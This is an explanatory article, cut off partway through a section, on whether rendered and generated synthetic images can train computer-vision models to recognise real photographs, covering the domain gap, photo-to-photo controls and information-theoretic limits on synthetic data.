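# Can synthetic images teach a model to recognise real photographs?

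## What synthetic training images are and what is in dispute

Synthetic training images are pictures that a computer makes to teach a recognition program what things look like. They can be rendered or generated. To render an image, a program takes a description of a three-dimensional scene, simulates the light in it, and calculates what a camera placed there would record. Generated images come from a statistical model, such as the ones behind text-to-image services, that has been fitted to a very large collection of real pictures. He, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Is synthetic data from generative models ready for image recognition?*, count both kinds as synthetic data, but *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) uses "synthetic" only for rendered images and excludes the output of generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image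 generators.

Models trained on synthetic images are nearly always meant to recognise things in photographs, but the results are often disappointing. Tang and Jia, in *A New Benchmark*, trained a neural network on renders of ten kinds of object. It classified 98% of new renders correctly but only 25% of photographs, where random guessing would have got 10%. People disagree about why accuracy drops like this. Synthetic images may always lack something needed to recognise the real world, or these may have been the wrong synthetic images and better ones would work.

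### Learning from labelled images

A recognition model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. ResNet-50, the standard network design used for Tang and Jia's two scores, has about 23.5 million. The function takes in the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. Every training image has a label giving the right answer. After each small batch of images, the training program measures how far the scores were from the labels, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The model learns what a bus looks like through these adjustments, without a written description. Harder tasks need more detailed labels. A detector learns from boxes around objects, and a segmentation model learns from maps that assign a class to every pixel.

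A model of this size can memorise its training images, so good scores on them prove little. Researchers therefore hold some images back. ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) reports that it is split into 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation (comparing versions of a model) and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers keep the test labels secret. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains that releasing them would make it too easy for entrants to tune their models to the test.

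*Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that a model's score on held-back images predicts its later performance only if the training and test images are drawn independently from the same distribution, meaning that one process determines which images appear and how often. The aim is to know the model's average error over P, the distribution of real images and their labels. This error is R = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where x is an image, y its label, f the model and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, and a test set drawn from P estimates it. Synthetic training deliberately breaks the condition by drawing the training images from a different distribution, Q. A low error under Q implies a low error under P only if there is some further relationship between the two distributions.

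Anyone who trains on synthetic images needs two tests. A same-source test uses new images from the process that made the training images, such as fresh output from the same renderer. A real test uses photographs (or real scans, in medicine) that played no part in training or tuning. Photographs used for tuning are excluded because a researcher who trains twenty models and keeps the one that does best on some photographs has, in effect, learned from those photographs. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues avoided this problem in *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), which compared thirteen image generators as sources of training data. They chose the final version of each classifier by its error on held-back synthetic images, and only then tested it on real ones.

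### How a renderer makes an image

A renderer needs a scene: the shapes of the objects, usually as meshes of small triangles, the material of each surface, the lamps, and a camera with a position and a lens. The textbook chapter *Photorealistic Rendering and the Ray-Tracing Algorithm* describes the standard method. For each pixel the program sends a ray from the camera into the scene and finds the first surface it hits. It then computes how much light arrives at that point. A small lamp of power Φ, at distance r, delivers

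Φ cos θ / (4πr²)

per unit of area, where θ is the angle by which the surface tilts away from the lamp. That holds only if a second ray, from the point to the lamp, meets nothing on the way. If it does meet something, the point is in shadow. The description of the material then fixes what share of the arriving light leaves towards the camera. Light that bounces off other surfaces first requires further rays, which is where most of the computing time can go. The method treats light as particles travelling along rays and ignores its wave behaviour, which makes little difference for objects centimetres or metres across.

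Many game engines use rasterisation, which projects the triangles straight onto the image. It is faster than ray tracing but reproduces soft shadows and reflections less faithfully. The dataset tool presented in *Kubric* (Greff, Belletti and colleagues, 2022) uses ray tracing, although it can be several orders of magnitude slower.

Labelling synthetic images takes almost no extra work, because the program that places the objects records where everything is. A sample *Kubric* script sets up a floor, a light and a camera, scatters eight random objects, simulates how they move and collide, and renders the result. With each picture, it saves the distance of every pixel from the camera, the outline of each object, the direction each surface faces, and the motion between frames. Changing the random seed produces a different scene.

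Tang and Jia's method is simpler. They took a 3D model from ShapeNet, a public repository, and put it in an empty scene with one point light of random strength and position. They placed the camera at random on a sphere around the object, gave the object a random material, rendered it, and pasted the result over a background. They labelled each image with the class of its 3D model. The surface textures came from a library of real images, so a render can contain parts of photographs.

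### How a generative model makes an image

Most current generators are diffusion models, and the version that made them cheap enough for wide use comes from Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. During training, an encoder compresses each real image into a smaller array of numbers, z. The program mixes random noise ε into z, a little or a lot depending on a step number t, and a neural network has to estimate the noise from the mixture z_t and the caption c. Training minimises the average of

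‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

over the whole collection, where ε_θ is the network's estimate. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and a prompt, removes part of the estimated noise, and repeats this some tens of times. A decoder turns the cleaned-up array into pixels.

A generator derives everything it produces from the pictures in its training set, and nothing in this procedure simulates light or a camera. *LAION-5B* (2022) reports that Stable Diffusion, the public model that grew out of this work, was trained on subsets of a web-scraped collection of captioned images.

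Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022), in *Fake it till you make it*, used Stable Diffusion to build a copy of ImageNet without ImageNet's photographs. They typed in the name of each class and labelled every resulting picture with that name. For "papillon" they got butterflies, the word's meaning in French, instead of the breed of toy spaniel it refers to in ImageNet. Adding the parent category to the prompt ("papillon, toy spaniel") produced the dogs. Unlike a rendered image, whose label is taken from the scene itself, a generated image is labelled with what was requested, and the picture may not match. To address this, He and colleagues used a language model to expand "airplane" into prompts such as "a white airplane hovering over a beach and a city", then used a separate recognition model to discard pictures it could not confidently match to their class.

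### Why people want them, and how the practice grew

One reason to use synthetic images is that real photographs are slow to label. Outlining everything in a single street photograph took annotators 60 minutes for one well-known dataset and 90 for another, according to Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) in *Playing for Data*. Even then, the outlines are often rough, and Nikolenko (2019), in *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning*, guessed that correcting those in one popular collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A render's outlines are exact to the pixel. Synthetic images can also show things that cameras rarely catch, which *From Unity Simulation to Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (2026) lists as an advantage alongside control and cost. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, add that synthetic images can replace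 sensitive personal data. Privacy matters most in face recognition, where Boutros, Struc and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition*, expect legal and ethical objections to using real faces to become a major obstacle.

Researchers used rendered images to test algorithms before they used them to train models. Nikolenko traces synthetic image sequences back to the late 1980s, when researchers used them to test algorithms for optical flow, the apparent motion between two frames, which is very hard to label by hand. The *Flying Chairs* dataset of 2015, used to train networks to estimate optical flow, contains about 22,000 pairs of frames in which computer-modelled chairs move across real backgrounds.

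Video games provide ready-made virtual worlds from which researchers can take training images. Researchers had already used the editing tools of *Half-Life 2* to train pedestrian detectors when Richter and colleagues turned to *Grand Theft Auto V*. They had no access to the game's code, so they intercepted its instructions to the graphics hardware and used them to identify the mesh, texture and shading program behind each patch of the picture. An annotator could then click once on a patch of pavement to label the same surface in all the other frames. The team labelled 25,000 street scenes in 49 hours and estimated that older methods would have taken at least 12 person-years.

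Generated images came into use as the generators improved. The early attempts used GANs and stayed small or specialised. In 2022, text-to-image diffusion models could produce pictures of almost any class from its name, and both He and colleagues and Sariyildiz and colleagues tried them that year. Rendering is still used. *Isekai3D SDG* (Karp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA platform that records simulated gameplay once and then replays it under different cameras and rendering settings. *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (2026) combines the two techniques by passing game frames through a diffusion model and a second image-translation model to make them look more like photographs. The resulting frames keep the renderer's layout but get their surface appearance from the generator, so they may have the faults of both.

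### The domain gap

The difference between the training images and the real test images is usually called the domain gap, a term that also covers the accuracy lost because of it. *Meta-Sim* (Kar, Prakash and colleagues, 2019) divides it into an appearance gap and a content gap. The appearance gap is the difference in how things look, including texture, light, noise and the effects of lens and sensor. The content gap is the difference in what the images show and how often, including the objects, their poses and layouts, and rare cases. The paper gives the example of a rendered dataset that artists and engineers modelled on streets in Karlsruhe. Making its images look more realistic would do little to prepare a car for Tokyo, which has heavier traffic and high-rise buildings.

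*Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE* (2023) defines the appearance gap and the content gap in terms of probability. If y is what is in the scene and x is the pixels, the probability of a given image is p(y) · p(x | y). The appearance gap is the difference between real and synthetic images in p(x | y), how a thing looks given what it is. The content gap is the difference in p(y). This division suits renders better than generated images. *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023) adds a "quality gap" for structural failures such as two-headed fish, which are hard to classify as differences in either appearance or content.

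Coverage is how fully a set of synthetic images includes, or comes close to, everything that occurs in real ones. A set that shows every dog from the front, in the middle of the frame, on a lawn has poor coverage, even if each image could pass for a photograph. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measure coverage as the share of real images that have at least one synthetic image in their immediate neighbourhood, judging closeness by the features that a pretrained network extracts.

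One response to the gap is to make synthetic images more varied rather than more realistic. In domain randomisation, the program varies textures, lights, poses and backgrounds far beyond what is plausible. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, applied this method to a robot that had to locate objects on a table. Their scenes had up to ten stray objects, a random number of lights, a camera that shifted from image to image, and surfaces in random plain colours, gradients or checks. They hoped that with enough variety "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation."

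Photographs also differ from one another, so a model would lose some accuracy on new photographs even if it were trained only on photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) rebuilt ImageNet's test set from new photographs, following the original procedure, to see whether published scores would hold. The photo-to-photo control is the accuracy that a model trained on one collection of photographs loses on another. It is needed to determine how much of a domain gap is due to the images being synthetic.

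### Four different claims

People who argue about whether synthetic images are good enough are sometimes arguing about different claims. "Good enough" should be defined in advance, because it can mean matching a model trained on photographs or just doing the job, such as locating a block accurately enough for a robot arm to pick it up. Synthetic-only training usually means that every labelled image for the task is synthetic, but other parts of the system may have been trained on photographs. He and colleagues mostly adjusted the last layer of a network already trained on real captioned images, while Tobin and colleagues trained some of their detectors from random starting values. Both count as synthetic-only, but the detectors trained from random values are much stronger evidence of what synthetic images can teach on their own.

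With that settled, there are at least four claims to keep apart:

(a) At least one synthetic dataset is enough to train a model for a given task. One working example proves this if the model is fairly tested on real photographs, however many other datasets fail.

(b) Today's usual synthetic data is sufficient. Testing this claim requires a survey of the renderers, generators and settings people actually use, and the answer can change from year to year. Tang and Jia's figures of 98% and 25% are relevant here, but they cover only one recipe among many.

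(c) Synthetic data can match photographs image for image. Testing this claim requires equal numbers of synthetic and real images, the same classes and the same training procedure. For renders, the cleanest comparison uses a digital twin, a rendered copy of a particular real scene, so that the two images differ as little as possible except in how they were made. For generated images, it uses a retrieval baseline, which means training on relevant photographs from the generator's own training data instead of its output. Synthetic images could be less useful one for one and still suffice if far more of them can be used. But greater numbers would not make up the difference if there is a transfer floor, an error on the real test that remains however many synthetic images are added.

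(d) No synthetic data can ever suffice. A single success on a task refutes this claim for that task, but no number of failed experiments can prove it, because a better dataset might succeed. Proving it requires an argument that covers every possible synthetic dataset. The obvious candidate comes from information theory and holds that a computer cannot put information about the world into an image unless someone gave it that information.

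## The same model tested on synthetic images and on photographs

Testing a model on synthetic images from the same source as its training images cannot reveal a fault that all those images share. If a renderer lights every object with a single small lamp, for example, a network may come to depend on the hard-edged shadows. It will keep scoring well on new renders, which have the same shadows, but may do worse on photographs taken under a cloudy sky, which don't.

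### Near-perfect on renders, poor on photographs

Tang and Jia published their scores of 98% and 25% in 2023, so the figures reflect the rendering and training methods of that time. They used the ten classes that ShapeNet shares with VisDA-2017, a benchmark that pairs older renders with photographs. All the networks started from random values, so they had no earlier training on photographs. The main runs used each render only once, for a total of 12.8 million images in 200,000 batches of 64. Tang and Jia then tested the networks on 60,000 new renders and on VisDA's photographs of the same ten classes.

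The experiment also included two larger networks with different designs, ViT-B and Mixer-B, and several strengths of augmentation, the random changes made to each training image before the network receives it. Weak augmentation crops and flips the image, and strong augmentation also rescales it and alters its colours. The table gives accuracy in per cent for networks trained without repeating any render.

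| Network | Augmentation | New renders | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 98.2 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-50 | weak | 98.1 | 27.5 |
| ResNet-50 | strong | 96.3 | 42.8 |
| ViT-B | none | 76.3 | 30.1 |
| ViT-B | strong | 64.3 | 30.9 |
| Mixer-B | none | 90.2 | 28.5 |
| Mixer-B | strong | 84.2 | 36.5 |

Choosing a network by its score on renders can mean picking the one that does worse on photographs. Without augmentation, ResNet-50 beats ViT-B by 22 points on renders but loses to it by 5 on photographs. Strong augmentation lowers ResNet-50's score on renders by about two points and raises its score on photographs by almost 18. Tang and Jia attribute this to strongly augmented renders being less like ordinary renders and more like photographs.

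The failure does not seem to come from the networks learning the backgrounds and ignoring the objects. The ResNet-50 that scored 98.2% still scored 96.4% when the test renders had no background. More variety in the training renders did not reliably improve accuracy on photographs either. VisDA's older renders vary little except in viewpoint and light. With strong augmentation, a ResNet-50 trained on a fixed set of them scored 33% on photographs, against 42% for one trained on a fixed set of Tang and Jia's renders. With weak augmentation, the network trained on the older renders scored two points higher than the other.

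Larger training sets did not help much either. In a separate series without augmentation, Tang and Jia repeatedly doubled the training set, up to 12.8 million renders. The score on synthetic images rose until it was almost perfect. The score on photographs improved less and hardly changed over the last four sizes. They concluded that there is "always a bottleneck" between synthetic and real data.

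"Always" is too strong, because in the paper's own experiments accuracy levelled off under one training method and rose again when the method changed. Strong augmentation added those 18 points without any new 3D models. In a later experiment, a network trained first on the 12.8 million renders and then on VisDA's renders scored 55% on the photographs, compared with 24% for training on VisDA's renders alone. The network that scored 55% had seen no photographs except the textures and backgrounds pasted into the renders.

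Tang and Jia also tested which kinds of variation matter. They fixed one factor at a time, trained a ResNet-50 on 120,000 renders without augmentation, and compared the result with the 87.6% they got when everything varied. The score fell to between 25% and 34% when they fixed the camera's position, to 50% when they gave every object a plastic surface, and to 80% when they made every surface metal. It fell by 7 to 19 points when they kept the camera at one distance, and by about one point when they fixed the lamp's position.

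The test images in this experiment were all renders, so these figures measure how badly a restricted set of renders prepares a network for an unrestricted set, rather than for photographs. A network trained without backgrounds scored 17.7% on ordinary renders but 94.8% on renders that also lacked backgrounds, because the second set matched its training images. The lamp had only a small effect, but every test render was also lit by one point of light, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network needs to see daylight, or a room with four lamps, before it can recognise photographs.

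*Leveraging Synthetic Data for Enhancing Egocentric Hand-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) compares detectors that find hands, and the objects they are handling, in images from head-mounted cameras. Detectors trained only on synthetic images scored 30 to 40 points below those trained on real ones. On one dataset, the gap shrank from 35 points to 12 when training also used unlabelled real images, and to about 1 with a small number of labelled ones. This suggests that the synthetic images had already taught the detector most of what it needed, though the gap remains a problem for someone with no labelled real images.

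### Equal on synthetic images, unequal on photographs

Synthetic-only training has come much closer to success with factory parts. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find 32 small components such as washers, screws and pneumatic fittings, some of which differ mainly in size. Each training set had 4,000 renders, a fifth of which were held back for validation. They tested the detectors on 508 real photographs containing 19,672 labelled objects. The conditions included studio light, direct sun, various surfaces and a camera mounted on a robot.

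The usual measure for detectors is mean average precision, or mAP. Average precision combines the share of objects that the detector finds with the share of its predicted boxes that are correct, and mAP is the mean over classes. In mAP@50, a predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. A stricter version averages over required overlaps from 50% to 95%.

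The two best recipes used the same 3D models but different surface materials. One used materials matched by hand to the real parts, and the other assigned them at random. On held-back renders from its own recipe, each detector scored 99.3 mAP@50. On photographs, random materials scored 95.1 and hand-matched materials 92.5, averaged over six training runs each. A stricter measure on the renders also favoured random materials, by 97.2 to 96.3, but this gap was smaller than the 2.6 points on photographs. The two detectors were also tested on different sets of renders, so their render scores are not directly comparable.

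Making the synthetic images more realistic did not always improve results on photographs. When Araya-Martinez and colleagues built their 3D models by scanning real parts, the scanned surfaces gave 86.6 mAP@50, while random materials on the same shapes gave 92.8. They think the scans had captured shadows and highlights from the room where they were made. Replacing random backgrounds with a reconstruction of the real test environment brought no improvement. Letting the parts fall and settle under simulated gravity helped more than any other single change they tested.

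Adding renders brought smaller and smaller gains here as well. The last increase in the training set raised the better recipe's score from 94.9 to 95.1. Scores levelled off near the top of the scale here, whereas in Tang and Jia's tests they levelled off with around a quarter of the photographs recognised correctly. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. A particular washer has one shape, so an exact 3D model of it can exist, but a general class such as those in VisDA includes many objects that nobody has modelled.

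*Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) tested five vision-language models, which relate images to text, on even simpler synthetic images. Each image showed one coloured shape on a black background, and the models had to say which cell of a three-by-three grid it was in. After training on 1,296 of these images, they scored between 96% and 100% on new ones with unfamiliar combinations of colour and shape. The models then answered the same kind of question, such as "Where is the person?", about COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They scored between 22% and 65%.

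Four of the five models had still improved on COCO photographs, by 13 to 21 points, so training on the coloured shapes had helped. CLIP, which matches images with captions and does not write answers, went from 12% to 100% on the shapes but stayed at 22% on photographs. When the researchers added three distracting shapes to each training picture, LLaVA-NeXT's score on photographs rose from 42% to 54%. The synthetic test could not show this improvement because the model already scored 100% on it.

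### Photographs from different collections

Some of each drop might have occurred with real training images too, and the photo-to-photo control measures that part. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) treat the synthetic-to-real gap as an especially hard case of a general problem that also appears when the weather or surroundings change.

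Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, measured how much worse models perform on a collection of photographs they weren't trained on. They trained classifiers and detectors for cars and people on each of six collections and tested them on all six. For deciding whether an image contained a car, average precision was 53.4 when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones, a drop of about half even though all the images were real. Both averages use each collection as the test set equally often, so differences in difficulty between collections cancel out.

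The losses varied widely between collections. A car classifier trained on Caltech-101, where most cars appear from the side, scored 96.9 on its own collection and 26.7 on the others. One trained on PASCAL, which shows cars from less usual angles, scored 35.2 on PASCAL and 32.6 on the others. A classifier for people trained on ImageNet did better on the other collections, averaging 33.9 compared with 20.7 on ImageNet, because some of them were much easier.

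Torralba and Efros suggest several causes. Collectors prefer certain scenes, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, and annotators disagree about what a label covers. Collections also differ in the images that do not contain the object. A classifier learns what a car is partly by contrast with these images, and those in another collection may show things that were absent from its training data. All of these problems can occur in photographs as well as in rendered images.

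The classifiers of 2011 relied on hand-designed features, but modern neural networks also lose much of their accuracy when tested on a different collection. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) trained the same neural detector on each of four collections. Two of these, Cityscapes and BDD100K, contain street scenes taken from cars. Detectors tested on their own collection scored 40.2 and 29.8 by the stricter version of mAP, while those tested on the other collection scored 27.5 in one direction and 2.5 in the other. Differences in class names explain little of this loss, because accepting labels with similar meanings raised the score by no more than 3.6 points for any pair of collections.

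A model can lose nearly all its accuracy when it is trained on one collection of photographs and tested on another. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) describes a detector for two kinds of mildew that scored 75.5 mAP@50 when trained on photographs from the test's own collection, but 0.1 on the same test when trained on another collection. One proposed reason is that the two collections' annotators drew boxes around diseased patches differently. If the training images had been synthetic, the low score would have looked like strong evidence against using them.

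Small corrections can also recover much of the performance a model loses when it moves from one photograph collection to another. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) studies models that predict where people will look in a picture. Such a model's performance falls by more than 40% on an unfamiliar collection, but adjusting a few parameters that describe the collection's biases closes 76% of the gap. Similarly, a few real labels made up most of the difference for the hand detectors.

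*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes the mildest version of the control, a rebuilt ImageNet test with 10,000 new images from the same photo-sharing site and a similar period. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on the new images. ResNet-152, a larger relative of ResNet-50, dropped from 78.3% to 67.0%. The researchers think the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the original scores almost exactly when they kept only the easiest candidate images.

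That estimate of the difference may be too high. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical bias in how the replication had matched the new images to the old ones by quality. After they measured quality again and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. A model can therefore lose little accuracy between two collections of photographs if the collections are truly alike.

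The models ranked almost the same on the rebuilt test as on the original. A model's new accuracy was about 1.11 times its old accuracy, minus 20.2 points. Accuracy on held-back photographs therefore overstated accuracy on new ones, but it was still a good basis for choosing between models. Tang and Jia's scores on renders were not a good basis for that choice, though they compared only three network designs, while *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* covered dozens of models.

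### Images that a network can tell apart

Even if a network can learn to distinguish renders from photographs, the renders do not necessarily lack anything important, because classifiers can also learn to tell collections of photographs apart. Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to name which of twelve collections an image came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with three very large web collections chosen for their variety. A modern network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Even a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

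Liu and He took this as a sign that the collections still differ in what they show. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) give good evidence for a more mundane explanation. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing an image to the network's input size leaves faint traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou made 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in the collection called DataComp. Three trained networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. When the researchers grouped real images by content, using features that are less sensitive to such traces, the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time.

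A network can separate two sets of images by marks that have nothing to do with recognising objects. Renders may well carry such marks. They do harm only if a recognition model comes to rely on them, which we can check by training the model on renders and testing it on photographs.

### Dividing a drop into its parts

With the right control, the arithmetic is simple. Let S be the score of a synthetic-trained model on new synthetic images, and R its score on a set of photographs. Let C be the score on those same photographs of an identical model trained on equally many photographs. Then

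S − R = (S − C) + (C − R)

The difference S − C is the part of the drop that would have occurred with real training images too. It includes the photo-to-photo loss and any difference in difficulty between the synthetic and real tests. The remainder, C − R, is the part caused by training on these synthetic images instead of photographs. Ideally, the control's training photographs come from a different collection than the test photographs. If they come from the same one, C will usually be higher, which makes C − R too large.

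Rizzoli and colleagues measured all three scores. They trained each model on 1,296 drawn shapes and, separately, on 1,296 COCO photographs balanced by position and type of object. For the model Qwen2-VL, S was 99%, R was 60% and C was 61%. The total drop from S to R is 39 points. Training on photographs still left a gap of 99 − 61 = 38 points, so only 1 point can be attributed to the training images being synthetic. The control had the advantage of training on COCO itself, so even 1 point may overstate the effect.

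The same calculation for all five models gives a less tidy result:

| Model | S | R | C | Total drop | Shared with photographs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 99 | 60 | 61 | 39 | 38 | 1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 100 | 65 | 64 | 35 | 36 | −1 |
| Molmo | 96 | 58 | 45 | 38 | 51 | −13 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 100 | 43 | 67 | 57 | 33 | 24 |
| CLIP | 100 | 22 | 36 | 78 | 64 | 14 |

A negative remainder means that the drawn shapes were better training data than the photographs. On average, the remainder is 5 points out of a drop of 49. Someone who compared only S and R would have attributed all 49 points to the synthetic images. However, these models had already learned from large numbers of photographs and could recognise a person or a dog before the experiment began. They only had to learn to name a position from the coloured shapes. It would be wrong to expect such a small remainder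 from a network that has to learn everything from synthetic images.

For the factory parts, by contrast, little of the drop is due to the photographs being a harder test. Araya-Martinez and colleagues did not train a detector on photographs alone, but they did add ten real images to each set of renders. This raised the better recipe's score on photographs from 95.1 to 98.8, close to its 99.3 on renders. A harder test therefore accounts for at most 0.5 of the original 4.2-point drop, and the other 3.7 points come from something the renders had failed to teach. If the ten images came from the same sessions as the test photographs, which seems likely, part of those 3.7 points may be familiarity with that setting, and photographs taken in another factory might not have helped as much.

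Tang and Jia did not report how ResNet-50 would score on their test after training only on other photographs, so C is missing and their drop can't be divided exactly. For a rough estimate, we can use drops between photograph collections from two other studies. ResNet-152 lost 11 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and the car classifiers of Torralba and Efros lost an average of 26, though by a different measure and with much weaker methods. Subtracting these losses leaves about 62 or 47 points of the 73-point drop, or about 42 or 28 of the 53-point drop with strong augmentation. By either estimate, ordinary differences between collections would explain less than half of the loss. The rest may not be due to how realistic the renders looked, because the renders also differed from the photographs in their objects, angles and backgrounds.

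## What information theory does and does not prove

Better-chosen objects, angles and backgrounds might have won back some of the accuracy that Tang and Jia's networks lost on photographs. An argument from information theory suggests, however, that part of such a loss is unavoidable whatever the images show. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, apply its central idea to Stable Diffusion, whose images cannot contain information that was missing from LAION-2B, the web collection it learned from. Spelled out, the argument runs:

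1. Everything a generator contains about the world comes from its training photographs.
2. A program computes the synthetic images from the generator and some random numbers.
3. Computation cannot add information about the world to what the photographs already contained.
4. A model trained on the synthetic images will therefore recognise real things less well than a model trained on the photographs.

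Only the statement about computation is a theorem. The claim that everything comes from photographs is false for renders and often false for generated images. The conclusion about recognition does not follow even when the other statements are true.

### The data processing inequality

The entropy of an unknown quantity Y, written H(Y), measures in bits how uncertain we are about it. It is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible values, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among ten equally likely classes has 3.32 bits. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once we know X. Mutual information is the difference between the two, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it:

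I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

It is zero if knowing X does nothing to narrow down Y, and it equals H(Y) if X settles Y completely.

Now let X be something about the world that we want a model to learn, such as the rule that connects real images with their labels. Let D be a collection of photographs and Z anything that a program computes from D. The notation X → D → Z means that Z depends on X only through D, so anyone who already has D learns nothing further about X from Z. The data processing inequality is then

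I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that D and Z together provide about X can be split in two ways, which must give the same total:

I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

The term I(X;Z|D) is the information Z adds about X once D is known, and by assumption it is zero. The term I(X;D|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;D).

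Z can be a generator, a million of its images, or a classifier trained on those images. Li and colleagues show that the bound stays the same however much randomness the program uses. A diffusion model, for example, starts each image from fresh noise. The noise makes the images differ from one another, but it has no connection with the world.

The theorem does not prove that synthetic images must lose information, because its two sides can be equal, as they would be if the program copied the photographs. Real generators do lose some information because they have limited capacity and their training is imperfect, but we cannot use the inequality to work out how much they lose or whether the lost information mattered.

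### The same limit for estimates

Two papers from 2026 instead use Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number θ. It is the average of (∂ log p(x;θ)/∂θ)², where p(x;θ) is the probability of the data x. It is large when a small change in θ would make the data much more or less probable. By the Cramér–Rao theorem, any estimate of θ that is right on average (unbiased) has a variance of at least 1 divided by the Fisher information.

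Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, consider a real sample D and a synthetic sample S whose distribution depends only on D. Writing J for Fisher information, they prove that

J(D and S together) = J(D)  and  J(S) ≤ J(D)

Synthetic data therefore add no information about θ to the real data, and on their own they contain at most as much as the real data did. This is because, once the real data D are fixed, the probability of the synthetic data S no longer depends on θ, so it drops out when we take the derivative with respect to θ.

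Suppose half the taxis in a city are yellow, and we have photographs of 100 taxis picked at random. An estimate of the yellow share from these photographs will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. A generator fitted to the photographs can produce images of a million more taxis. If it reproduces the colours faithfully, the yellow share in those images will be nearly the same as in the original 100, so the estimate will still typically be off by about 5 points.

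Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, derived the same limit for a trained generator but also found that a generator can improve an estimate. They trained a diffusion model on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion, then used its output to estimate statistics of that motion. These estimates were as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of real simulation, or 2.5 to 5 times the training data. The improvement stopped after about 4 nanoseconds of synthetic output.

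This does not contradict the theorem, because the Cramér–Rao limit applies only to unbiased estimates. A fitted generator smooths out random quirks of a small sample, which adds a little bias and can remove a lot of variance. Huang and colleagues divide the remaining error into three parts: error from drawing a finite number of synthetic samples, the generator's own bias, and variation due to the particular real data and training run that produced the generator. Drawing more synthetic samples shrinks only the first part towards zero. With images, the other two may be one source of a transfer floor.

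### Information in an image and in a training set

People arguing about "the information in synthetic images" often confuse the information a single image contains about its own label with the information a whole training set contains about the rule that connects real images with their labels.

Renders can contain almost all the information needed to identify their own labels. If Tang and Jia's ten classes were equally common, ResNet-50's 98.2% accuracy on new renders implies, by Fano's inequality, that the renders contained at least 3.1 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify their labels. The photographs also contained enough information to identify their labels, since people could recognise the objects. Yet the same network got most of the photographs wrong, because it had not learned from the renders the rule that works for photographs.

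The two quantities can differ widely. In an extreme case, every cat in a training set is drawn as a red square and every dog as a blue one. With equal numbers of each, every drawing contains one bit of information about its label, but the set contains no information about how to tell real cats from real dogs.

The data processing inequality holds for both quantities but has a different meaning for each. For a single photograph, it implies that blurring, sharpening or compressing the picture cannot make it more informative about its label. This does not limit synthetic training images, because nobody makes them by processing the test photographs. Synthetic images have their own labels, which can be easier to read than those of real images. Any limit on synthetic training has to concern the training set and the real labelling rule, and the rest of this section uses X in that sense.

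### What goes into a render

A renderer computes its images from expert knowledge, measurements and physics rather than from a collection of photographs. Geng and colleagues themselves distinguish the older practice of simulation designed by experts from generators that learn from earlier data. An artist who models a bus knows how many wheels it has and where the doors are. A laser scan records the shape of a real object. The formula for the light arriving from a lamp comes from physics. In the notation above, some arrows run from X to Z without passing through D, so the inequality I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) does not apply.

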